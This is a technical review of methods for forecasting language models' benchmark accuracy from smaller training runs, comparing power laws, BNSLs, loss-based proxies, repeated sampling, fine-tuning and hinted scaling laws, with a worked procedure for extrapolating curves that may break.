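Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17.6 billion parameters on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. For the main comparison, they fixed the amount of training data at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted both formulas to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their list of experiments includes about ten of these larger runs, three at the largest size.

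The table shows each forecast's mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column is for a three-constant version of the power law, which adds a ceiling below 100%.

| Benchmark | Task | Power law | BNSL | Power law with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Science questions | 1.86 | 5.55 | 1.43 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.66 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
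| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.51 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a continuation | 2.98 | 1.73 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande | Resolving pronouns | 1.19 | 3.63 | 1.22 |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 2.59 | 4.24 | 2.90 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting a last word | 2.58 | 0.43 | 1.70 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 5.59 | 8.07 | 6.35 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.71 | 2.93 | 1.25 |
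| LBPP | Programming | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 2.03 | 2.54 | 1.50 |

The power law and the BNSL each won on six benchmarks. The power law's lower average error comes entirely from ARC-Easy and GSM8K. Without those two, both formulas have an average error of 1.7 points. This is a narrow win for the simpler curve, and a different choice of benchmarks could have reversed it.

The BNSL fit the smaller models more closely than the power law did, but it forecast the larger ones less accurately. In a related comparison that averages over benchmarks, its typical error was 0.7 points on the data used for fitting, against 1.1 for the power law, and 2.0 points on the larger models, against 1.5. The same comparison included two methods that first predict the loss on correct answers and then convert that loss into accuracy. Both did much worse, with errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. Krajewski and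 colleagues think this is because errors in the first step grow in the second.

They also moved the cutoff between fitting and testing to see how much data each method needs. The power law stayed reliable over the widest range of cutoffs, and the BNSL's range was nearly as wide.

### What went wrong on GSM8K

GSM8K was the hardest benchmark to forecast with either formula. The absolute and relative errors together imply that the larger models solved about 58% of its problems on average, so errors of 5.6 and 8.1 points are substantial. A BNSL that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to all their runs gives an accuracy of about 40% at the cutoff and 71% at the largest size, so a forecast of no further progress would have missed by about 18 points, far more than either formula did.

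The constants of that fit suggest why the BNSL did poorly. The fit places the GSM8K break at $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, about 16 times the compute of the largest model, and makes the break so gradual that going from 10% to 90% of the change in slope takes a ten-million-fold increase in compute. The other eleven benchmarks have the same problem to varying degrees, since their fitted breaks also lie beyond the largest run. The formula was using the start of a very broad bend to match a gentle curve, rather than joining two observed power laws, and the addition experiments showed how poorly such data determine what comes after a break.

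The fitted limit for GSM8K accuracy is also impossible, at 152%. Predicted accuracy under the fitted formula passes 100% at around $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, only about five times the largest model's compute. This fit includes the larger models, so it did not produce the 8.07-point error, but a fit to fewer points is unlikely to be better constrained.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the BNSL directly to accuracy, which allowed its limit to exceed 100%. They could have avoided this part of the problem by fitting the error rate instead and requiring its limit to be at least zero. The simpler law has limits of 0% and 100% built in, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of these limits. It would be useful to repeat the test with a properly bounded BNSL.

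The results for the power law with a ceiling support the same conclusion. The BNSL had beaten the plain power law on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, where the fitted ceilings were between 90% and 95%. The ceiling adds one constant, which lets the power law level off early, and that was enough for it to beat the BNSL on PIQA and HellaSwag. But Krajewski and colleagues consider the fitted ceilings of 51% for WebQS and 78% for Winogrande unlikely to be correct, even though the forecasts over this short range were good.

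On seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, the fitted ceiling was 100%, which makes the three-constant formula identical to the two-constant one. The errors still changed, from 5.59 to 6.35 points on GSM8K and from 1.54 to 0.70 on LBPP. The difference must come from the fitting procedure, which used a different routine and weighted large misses differently. On LBPP, changing the procedure removed nearly all of the BNSL's advantage.

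Krajewski and colleagues fitted the two formulas to different data. For the power law, they generally left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing level, because low scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. For the BNSL, they generally kept any run above guessing level, which they found helped. Both choices are reasonable, but the test therefore doesn't show how well either formula forecasts from models that are still at guessing level. The power law cannot be fitted to a model that solves no problems, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

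### How often is there a simple curve to find?

The Apple results make accuracy look fairly predictable, whichever formula is used. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found it less predictable. The paper re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, and on 18 of them (39%) accuracy closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the validation loss (the loss on text held out from training). On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

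The 39% figure is better read as evidence that a forecaster who assumes a simple shape for an arbitrary task will often be wrong. It does not mean that scaling laws fail 61% of the time, because Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of existing curves and did not measure forecasting errors. They also tested for only one kind of regularity, a near-linear relationship with transformed loss. A task with a breakthrough therefore counts as irregular, even though the BNSL was designed to describe such tasks.

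Their other finding is more troubling for anyone choosing a formula, because it concerns the data. They compared two studies that had both trained models on a web-text dataset called C4 and tested them on ten of the same tasks. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends:

- CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies had used different numbers of answer choices.
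- BoolQ showed no trend in the study whose models covered only a narrow range of losses, and a clearer one where the range was wider.
- MMLU improved in both, but with very different noise and shape.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using the question-answering task CoQA. Which training dataset looked better at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on C4 or on computer code. A scaling law that uses compute instead of loss avoids this problem, but it still depends on the rest of the training recipe.

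In the Apple study, Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, with budgets of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. These models performed at guessing level on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, while models trained with the same budget on the mixture that included mathematics solved around 40% of GSM8K. No formula fitted to one set of models would have predicted the other set's scores.

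The two papers are therefore less opposed than they seem. Krajewski and colleagues held the recipe fixed and chose twelve popular benchmarks on which their models made clear progress. Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider set of tasks, across studies with different setups. Accuracy can be quite predictable in the first case and unpredictable in the second.

### Replacing the formula with a neural network

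If tasks follow so many different shapes, one option is to predict accuracy without a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small neural network to do this. Given a new run's accuracy over the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, the network predicts accuracy over the remaining 80%. It has 19.5 million parameters and was trained on 144 published training runs, which cover six model sizes and 24 datasets.

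The method's mean absolute error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, a standard kind of S-curve. Given the start of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for logistic curves. Its uncertainty estimates were also quite accurate, since ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

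The paper includes the BNSL as another baseline, and the extra flexibility of a break evidently gave it no overall advantage over the logistic curve. The logistic curve had the lower error on six of the ten published rows of results, and the BNSL on four. Their average errors over the ten rows are almost the same, at 3.6 points for the logistic curve and 3.5 for the BNSL. But one of those rows combines the 57 subjects of MMLU, and counting each subject separately raises the BNSL's average to about 3.9 points. The BNSL did have the lowest error of any method on BoolQ, a reading task.

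Both formulas predict accuracy from loss, and the researchers gave them the true future loss, an advantage a real forecaster would not have. But the formulas also had a serious disadvantage, because each used one curve per task for every run and, unlike the neural network, could not adjust to a run's early accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports that the network keeps about 90% of its improvement over logistic curves when it is given only past accuracies and no token probabilities. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a run's early accuracies, and a formula that adjusted to them might close some of the gap.

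The errors of both formulas were largest on other model families, which had different data, sizes and in one case a different architecture. They were around four times as large as the errors on new seeds of familiar runs. This agrees with the finding that trends depend on the setup.

It is unclear whether these results apply to mathematics. The network forecasts the later part of a training run already under way, not the performance of a larger model that has yet to be trained. All 66 tasks are also classification tasks, whereas GSM8K and MATH require a model to write out its answer, and the paper notes that tasks of this kind may scale differently.

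### What decides the contest

Adding constants lets a curve fit the true trend more closely, but it also lets the curve fit the noise, and the resulting forecast error grows as the curve is extrapolated further. Suppose a researcher has 25 runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis and spanning a factor of 100 in compute, and that each result contains random noise of the same typical size. The table shows the forecast error due to noise alone, as a multiple of the noise in one run, for a straight line and for two curves with more constants.

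| Target model's compute, relative to the largest run | Straight line (2 constants) | Parabola (3 constants) | Cubic (4 constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 30 |

Within the range of the data, the choice between the cubic and the straight line hardly matters. Ten times beyond it, the cubic's error is about twelve times the straight line's. Unlike a cubic, a BNSL eventually becomes straight on logarithmic axes, so its errors should not grow in quite this way. But its six constants let it bend as freely as a cubic close to the data. The power law in log accuracy is a straight line on suitable axes, so the second column applies to it fairly directly.

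All these errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so extra data helps. Averaging over seeds also helps. Caballero and colleagues note that collecting enough points can take a lot of compute, so organisations with more compute may get better forecasts.

On GSM8K, for example, the Apple models passed 5% accuracy at about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, by the fit described above. The power law therefore had only about 15 usable runs, which covered a factor of 20 in compute, and had to forecast over a factor of 6.7. The runs covered a far wider range on benchmarks where small models already score well above guessing. This difference probably explains much of why both formulas did worst on GSM8K, the only mathematics benchmark.

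Simpler curves have a drawback that the table does not show. If the true curve bends in a way that a two-constant law cannot follow, better data will not correct the forecast. A BNSL should then forecast better, provided that the fitted range includes the bend and a good number of points beyond it. Caballero and colleagues mostly tested it under favourable conditions like these, as their plots generally cover the region around a break. The Apple runs had no clear break inside their range, and the simpler curve did slightly better.

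Neither formula can predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data. On GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, a power law in log accuracy through the scores of the models with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters predicts about 3% for the largest model, which scored 80.4%. The rule of leaving out runs within 5 points of guessing would have ruled out this forecast, but also any other, because only one of the seven smaller models scored above 5%.

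## How can mathematical accuracy be forecast when small models score near zero?

When every small model scores near zero, a forecaster has to extrapolate something other than accuracy. Researchers have tried extrapolating loss and converting it into accuracy, sampling thousands of answers to each problem, fine-tuning the small models on the task, and giving them hints. In the most striking result so far, researchers gave hints to models that solved at most about 2% of GSM8K problems, and used the results to predict the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. That model scored 25.9%, within 3 percentage points of the prediction. But each method relies on a relationship between accuracy and what the forecaster measures instead, and that relationship may not hold at larger scales.

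### Why scores near the floor are not enough

A standard forecast of accuracy fits an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The constant $\beta_1$ sets how steeply accuracy rises and $\beta_0$ sets where. Two models are enough to determine both, but near the floor the answer depends almost entirely on noise. Suppose a model scores 1.0% and another with ten times the compute scores slightly higher. The table extends the curve through both to a model with a thousand times the compute of the second.

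| Second model's score | Forecast for the large model |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 5% |
| 3.0% | 47% |

On a test of 256 problems with one answer each, a score of 1.5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so all three rows could reflect the same underlying ability. More problems would reduce the noise, but a few lucky guesses could still be mistaken for the start of an improvement in accuracy.

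In an extreme case from *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, and it predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The true score was 12%, so the prediction was off by 88.2 points, while a prediction of zero would have been off by only 12.

Leaving out models that score near the floor, as Krajewski and colleagues did, avoids such absurd forecasts but often leaves no data to fit. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task.

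### Predicting loss first, then accuracy

Loss keeps falling even while accuracy stays near zero, so one approach is to extrapolate loss and then convert it into accuracy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3. They first fitted a line relating training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which falls as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. They then fitted a sigmoid relating this loss to accuracy. The second fit also included the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models in the first fit and so provided data further up the curve.

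Their published example is ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) also uses two stages, but only for tasks in which a model ranks a fixed set of options. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is less obvious what to measure when the model has to write its own answer, as on GSM8K.

The Delphi ladder, released in 2026 by the open-model project Marin, extends the method to GSM8K. It contains models trained with one recipe on compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 628 billion tokens. According to the model card for a smaller model, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a preregistered forecast of the largest model's final loss was accurate to within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the training run.

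For GSM8K, Marin first extrapolates bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text. This form of loss doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. Marin then converts it into accuracy using a sigmoid fitted to models from outside the ladder. This second step draws on *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), which fits trends across existing public models and finds that 10 to 20 of them are enough for many predictions. According to the card, accuracy stays near chance below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs even as the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The card's 0.2% figure is for the overall loss, not GSM8K accuracy.

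Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the GSM8K procedure on the same ladder. They measured bits per byte (BPB) on worked solutions and fitted

$$\text{BPB} = L_\infty + A\,10^{-\alpha C}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma(b_1\,\text{BPB} + b_0).$$

Fitting both equations only to smaller Delphi models produced an almost flat forecast at zero, which missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 points. Replacing compute with loss did not help, because the second equation was still fitted only to near-zero accuracies.

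Adding eleven stronger outside models fixed the second equation, but the forecasts were still poor when they held out several of the larger Delphi models. The predicted BPB was slightly wrong, and the largest model was on the steep part of the sigmoid, where small errors matter most. Differentiating shows how the error grows:

$$\frac{d\,\text{accuracy}}{d\,\text{BPB}} = b_1 \times \text{accuracy} \times (1-\text{accuracy}).$$

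Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as BPB falls by 0.2, which makes $b_1$ about −22. An error of 0.01 in BPB then shifts the forecast by 0.2 points if the model solves 1% of problems, but by about 4 points if it solves 26%. If BPB is around 0.5, that error is only 2%, and two measurements of the same Delphi models can differ by this much. Van Adrichem and colleagues' figures differed from Marin's by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at worst, because of differences in the prompt and the choice of problems.

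This agrees with the Apple comparison in the previous section, in which two-stage forecasts did worse than direct ones. The choice of proxy did not seem to be the cause there, because Krajewski and colleagues found that most of the proxies they tried followed accuracy closely, with a fitted curve accounting for more than 95% of the variation.

Extrapolating the loss far enough is also hard. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to independent samples of small training runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. A forecaster cannot estimate that limit well until the loss curve begins to level off. Marin's accurate forecast shows that extrapolating from a careful ladder can work over a factor of 300, at least for average loss.

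Converting loss to accuracy is also difficult because the link between loss and ability depends on the training data, and outside models are trained on different data. This is probably less serious when loss is measured on GSM8K solutions, as Marin does, than on general text. The outside models must also be better at mathematics than the model whose score is being forecast, so a developer training the strongest model in the world would have none to use.

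### Smoother measures of ability

Continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, can improve while accuracy is zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises earlier work in which sudden jumps in performance largely disappear under such measures. However, Snell, Wallace and colleagues, whose fine-tuning method appears below, still saw jumps in the probability of the correct answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Continuous measures therefore help with forecasting on some tasks but not all.

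In mathematics, the probability a model assigns to one solution also differs from its ability to solve the problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, note that a problem can have several valid solutions and that a tokenizer can represent the same text in more than one way. The probability of a single reference solution leaves out all the others, so a model could get better at solving a problem in a different way while that probability hardly changes.

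Averaging can also hide progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* calls average validation loss an arbitrary bottleneck because it combines a huge number of token losses into one and obscures the useful ones. In a worked solution, choosing the right operation may take only a few tokens, and most of the rest is ordinary language that even a weak model predicts well.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether loss on reference solutions could rank weak models correctly. They chose seven models from several families that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems, and determined the true order by sampling 4,096 answers per problem. They scored each ranking by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Loss on reference solutions scored 0.33, about the same as sampling two answers per problem. On seven models that were near zero on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark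 of difficult questions from many disciplines, it scored −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The test was hard because the models in each group had nearly equal scores and came from different families. Loss would probably be more useful for ranking models of different sizes within a single ladder.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Another solution is to measure accuracy itself much more precisely. Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, samples answers to each problem until the model has succeeded $r$ times. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would most likely score zero in 100 attempts, but PassUntil would keep sampling until the model succeeded. Hu and colleagues usually set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts.

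They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found that very small success rates, around one in 100,000, rose steadily with size. Their formula is

$$\text{success rate} = \exp(-c\,N^{-\alpha}),$$

which is essentially the earlier formula for all-or-nothing scoring, with $N$ again the number of parameters. From the smaller models, they predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on the programming benchmark HumanEval with a deviation of 0.05%, before training it.

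That forecast is remarkably accurate, but it covers only one programming benchmark, and the method has some technical problems. The estimate $r/K$ is too high on average when success is rare. For a true success rate of one in 10,000, its average is about nine times too high with $r=1$ and about twice too high with $r=2$. The overestimate is much larger for weak models than for strong ones, so a scaling law fitted to these estimates makes progress look slower than it is. The estimate $(r-1)/(K-1)$ avoids this bias but needs at least two successes.

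The method also takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 attempts at each of 256 problems would require generating 25.6 million solutions per model. It works only where guessing almost never succeeds, because lucky guesses would otherwise hide small improvements. GSM8K meets that condition much better than a multiple-choice test does.

Some curves still bend under this measure. Hu and colleagues found tasks on which the success rate grew faster than their formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. They rule out multi-step reasoning as the cause and suggest that the models may contain several competing circuits (parts of the network that carry out particular procedures), an idea others had used to explain grokking. A forecast from the smallest models would have been too low on those tasks.

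An option that needs less compute is to give every model a fixed number of attempts and use pass@k. If two models have a 0.1% and a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, their pass@100 scores are about 10% and 63%, which are easy to tell apart. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) measured pass@k on 128 GSM8K problems and found that with a larger $k$, the curve against pretraining compute was steeper and closer to a pure power law.

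A clean curve for pass@100 does not by itself predict ordinary accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to predict it by fitting accuracy as a joint function of scale and $\log_2 k$, then setting $k$ to 1. This generally improved on the standard sigmoid but did worse than their hints. On HLE, they also found almost no relation between models' rankings by pass@50 and by average accuracy ($\tau = 0.05$), so the two measures may reflect different abilities.

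### Bringing the rise forward with fine-tuning

A weak model that scores zero when it sees only a few solved examples may do better after training on hundreds of them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use this to predict when few-shot accuracy will start to rise. They fine-tuned partly trained checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models, on GSM8K and other tasks. With fine-tuning, accuracy started to rise at a higher pretraining loss, when the models were weaker, and with more fine-tuning data it started to rise at a higher loss still.

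They describe accuracy as a flat line followed by a sloping one:

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max\bigl(E(D) - L,\,0\bigr) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C_0.$$

Here $L$ is pretraining loss, $B$ is the floor, $A$ is the slope of the rise, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the rise starts after fine-tuning on $D$ examples. The remaining letters are constants. Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together using models that score near the floor without fine-tuning. They then set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which models will start to improve without fine-tuning.

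This method takes fairly little compute, because a developer can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of training many models. The most useful results come from fine-tuning on small sets, often a few hundred examples, since these are closest to the case of no fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues give those results more weight in the fit.

On four benchmarks, including GSM8K, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. That error can correspond to a large difference in compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found, reducing it from 2.3 to 2.2 takes about 2.4 times as much compute. In the best cases, the method could predict the start of the rise with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, so the error could make up much of that fourfold difference. The paper sensibly gives a range of likely values, which often has a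 fairly long tail.

The method also predicts only where the rise starts. Snell and colleagues chose a straight line for the rise because it marks the starting point clearly, not because it predicts later accuracy well. That may be enough for a safety team that wants to know when an ability might first appear, but the method would not have predicted the largest Delphi model's score of 25.9%.

### Giving the models hints

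Hinted scaling laws make the problems easier instead of changing the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues give models a varying amount of help, $H$, where $H = 0$ is the original benchmark. They use three kinds of help:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.3$, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words. At $H = 0.3$, it leaves 30% of them visible.
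- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the weaker model writes its answer.

For truncation and masking, the researchers remove the final answer from the solution, so the model can't simply copy it. Logit mixing adds the two models' logits, the raw scores that they convert into probabilities:

$$s = z_{\text{model}} + H\,z_{\text{teacher}}.$$

This amounts to multiplying the model's probability for each token by the teacher's probability raised to the power $H$, then rescaling. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model gives the right one a 10% chance while the teacher gives it 90%. The mixture gives it 25% at $H = 0.5$, 50% at $H = 1$ and 90% at $H = 2$.

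Accuracy rises smoothly with $H$, even for models that score near zero without help. On GSM8K, the Delphi models stay at the floor until about $10^{22}$ FLOPs. When masking left half of each solution visible, van Adrichem and colleagues found that all but the smallest models (those below $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs) solved more than 7% of the problems. The researchers therefore fit one formula to all models and hint levels:

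$$\text{accuracy} = \max\bigl(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr).$$

$F$ is the floor, $A$ is the ceiling and $B$ is the level from which the sigmoid rises. The formula assumes that help and scale are interchangeable at a fixed rate, so raising $H$ by 1 has the same effect as raising $C$ by $\beta_2/\beta_1$, at least above the floor.

An invented example with $A = 1$, $B = F = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1.5$, $\beta_2 = 6$ and $\beta_3 = -35.55$ shows why this helps.

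| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 0.09% | 1.7% | 26% |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.4% | 7.2% | 61% |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.7% | 26% | 88% |
| $10^{23}$ | 26% | 88% | 99% |

A forecaster with only the two smallest models could learn little from their scores without hints. But the difference between their hinted scores gives $\beta_1$, the effect of scale, and the difference between the hint columns gives $\beta_2$, the effect of help. Together these determine $\beta_3$. Setting $H = 0$ and $C = 23$ then gives the forecast of 26%. In this example, a full hint has the same effect as 10,000 times more compute, so the smallest model with a full hint scores the same as the largest without one.

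Not every kind of help provides this information. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried simply giving the model the correct answer with probability $H$. Its accuracy is then

$$H + (1-H)\times(\text{accuracy without help}),$$

which is the same for every model that scores zero without help. They prove that when hinted accuracy depends only on $H$ and unhinted accuracy, hinted scores can't improve the best possible forecast. A useful hint has to help some zero-scoring models more than others, because they differ in some underlying ability.

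### How accurate are hinted forecasts?

The main test used the Delphi ladder, with twelve compute budgets and three seeds at every budget except the largest. The teacher for logit mixing was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the worked solution in its prompt. The joint law, fitted to models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, predicted the $10^{23}$-FLOP model's GSM8K accuracy to within 3 points of the measured 25.9%. The standard sigmoid, fitted to the same models, was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs reduced the sigmoid's error only to 12 points.

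The standard curve was too high, instead of too low, when the researchers fitted it to just the three smallest models, whose compute was at most 1/5,600 of the largest model's. One would expect the error to change direction like this when the data barely constrain the curve. Hinted forecasts with logit mixing were much steadier, with an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum of 6.6 over nine choices of training set.

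Averaging over seeds was essential. With only the original seed at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Hints make weak models' abilities measurable, but a single unusual run can still skew a curve extrapolated over several factors of ten. Forecasts based on one run per budget are therefore likely to be considerably worse than the headline result.

Masking and truncation are easier to use because they need no teacher, but they were less reliable on Delphi. Beyond ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking forecasts were substantially too low and truncation forecasts substantially too high. Their average did well, partly because the errors cancelled, which might not happen on another ladder. Many Delphi models were also too weak to use a partial solution. Below $10^{22}$ FLOPs, they scored at most 12% even when truncation showed them the entire solution except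 the answer.

The researchers also tested masking and truncation on AIME and HLE, with families of models trained further after pretraining. In the Qwen2.5 case that produced the 88.2-point error, the average of the two hinted forecasts was off by 3.0 points. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error fell from 21 points with the standard curve to 4.3 with hints.

The size of this improvement partly reflects a weak baseline. The standard sigmoid runs from 0% to 100% with no fitted floor, so noise among weak models can look like the start of a steep climb. A BNSL or a curve with a fitted floor might have avoided some of the most extreme forecasts, although the data would still have contained little information about the rise. The 3-point error on Delphi is better evidence that hints help than the drop in the median, because it is small compared with the 25.9% score.

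Hints can also help compare weak models. On AIME, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the seven models that scored near zero about as well as five ordinary attempts did, and much better than loss on the reference solutions did. This can help a developer choose between two training recipes before either produces a model that can solve many problems.

The evidence for forecasting is still limited, mainly because there are few suitable ladders. Of the five families, only Delphi was designed as a ladder with one data recipe. Models within each of the other families may differ in more than size, so it is hard to tell whether a forecasting error comes from the formula or from a change in training.

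Another weakness of logit mixing appeared on Qwen2.5, where the teacher influenced small models more than large ones at the same value of $H$ because the small models' predictions were less confident. When the teacher and the model disagreed at $H = 1$, the teacher's top token ranked first in the mixture 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion one. As a result, small models sometimes scored higher than large ones. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the forecasting error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

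All three kinds of hint also depend on worked solutions. GSM8K includes them. For AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues had stronger models write them, and they used only HLE questions for which they could obtain a correct solution. Human experts could write solutions for a new competition. Open research problems have no known solutions to take hints from, so the method could not forecast success on a benchmark like FrontierMath Erdős.

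### Do these methods escape the limit found for addition?

Even with noiseless results, Caballero and colleagues could forecast performance beyond the break in the addition experiment only when those results reached roughly the scale of the break. Sampling many answers does not remove this limit, because it only reduces noise in measurements of the same curve. It can reveal a gradual rise from one success in 100,000 to one in 1,000, but it cannot distinguish curves that are nearly identical before a sharp break.

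Fine-tuning and hints can improve forecasts because they produce a different curve that rises at smaller scales. The Delphi forecast improved on the addition result by using models with a hundredth of the compute at which ordinary GSM8K accuracy began to rise from near zero.

This approach still requires some of the small models to respond to the help, and the forecaster must assume that a given amount of help always substitutes for the same increase in scale. This assumption could fail if the hint supplies the skill that weak models lack. For instance, a partial solution to a word problem may already contain the plan, leaving only the arithmetic. The hinted scores would then show how arithmetic improves with scale, while a larger model's unhinted score might depend on the scale at which models learn to plan. If planning appeared abruptly as models grew, the forecast could miss the improvement.

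The good result on GSM8K suggests that this was not a serious problem there, but that test and the fine-tuning tests were retrospective, using models that already existed. The small addition model would be good for finding failures because it has a sharp break and takes little compute to train. Researchers could reveal some digits of each answer as a hint, fit the joint law to training sets of well under 415 examples, and check whether it predicts the break.

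## How should a forecaster extrapolate a curve that may break?

A forecaster cannot rule out a sharp break just beyond the data, so the forecast should usually be a range that allows for one. The forecaster should produce this range by a fixed procedure and publish it before anyone trains the larger model. This works for a single series of models trained with the same recipe. To forecast progress across the whole field, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast the curve itself is shifting, because developers keep changing their recipes.

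### A procedure for one ladder

1. Fix the recipe, and tune every model on the ladder equally well. Li and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting the choices that can change a study's conclusions. Some choices matter far more than others. Lourie and colleagues halved the squared error of their forecasts by tuning separately for each combination of model size and data. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the error by 98%, while the way they counted parameters hardly mattered.
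2. Choose the measure. The target should be the score that matters for the decision, which is usually exact accuracy. But the forecaster should also record something that moves while accuracy is near zero, such as the hinted scores that van Adrichem and colleagues used.
3. Mark the floor and the ceiling before fitting. Otherwise the fitted curve can pass 100%, as the Apple BNSL did on GSM8K. The real ceiling can also be below 100% if the test contains faulty problems, as the original FrontierMath did.
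4. Train several seeds at each size. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed per compute budget, the average error of their forecasts tripled.
5. Compare formulas on held-out larger models, with the same data and the same fitting routine for each. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that the curve closest to the fitted points can be a poor forecaster. The candidates should include a simple curve, since one with two constants did about as well as the BNSL in the Apple comparison.
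6. Limit the distance. The 2021 estimate of $10^{35}$ parameters for MATH extended a trend by a factor of $10^{26}$. A sensible rule is to go no further beyond the largest model than the held-out test has gone, and to widen the range considerably if the decision requires more.
7. Publish the forecast beforehand, including the formula, its constants and the range. Marin did this for the loss of its largest Delphi model. Without a published forecast, a forecaster can always explain a miss by adding another break.

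### Forecasting a range instead of a line

Forecasters usually get a range by refitting the same formula to many resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the forecasts vary. This method accounts for noise and for uncertainty about the formula's constants, but it assumes that the formula is right. If every refitted curve has one break, the range doesn't account for a possible second break.

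Lee and colleagues address part of this problem with a prior-data fitted network, a neural network that learns to forecast by training on simulated curves. They generated 1.6 million curves from three families: curves that fall without a break, curves that fall with one to three breaks, and curves that fall, rise and fall again. Each falling segment follows one of the older formulas, M3 or M4. They then added noise, cut each curve at a random point, and trained the network to predict the rest from the part before the cut.

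At each point, the network assigns a probability to each of 1,000 ranges of values, so its forecast can be wide or narrow. The method is Bayesian, with the simulated curves as the prior (what the forecaster believes before seeing data). The network estimates which continuations are plausible given the observed points. The method needs no separate step to choose the number of breaks, because curves with different numbers of breaks all contribute to the forecast.

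The table shows the typical relative error of each method's central forecast.

| Curves | M4 | BNSL | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 for image classification | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| 44 for language tasks and small language models | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
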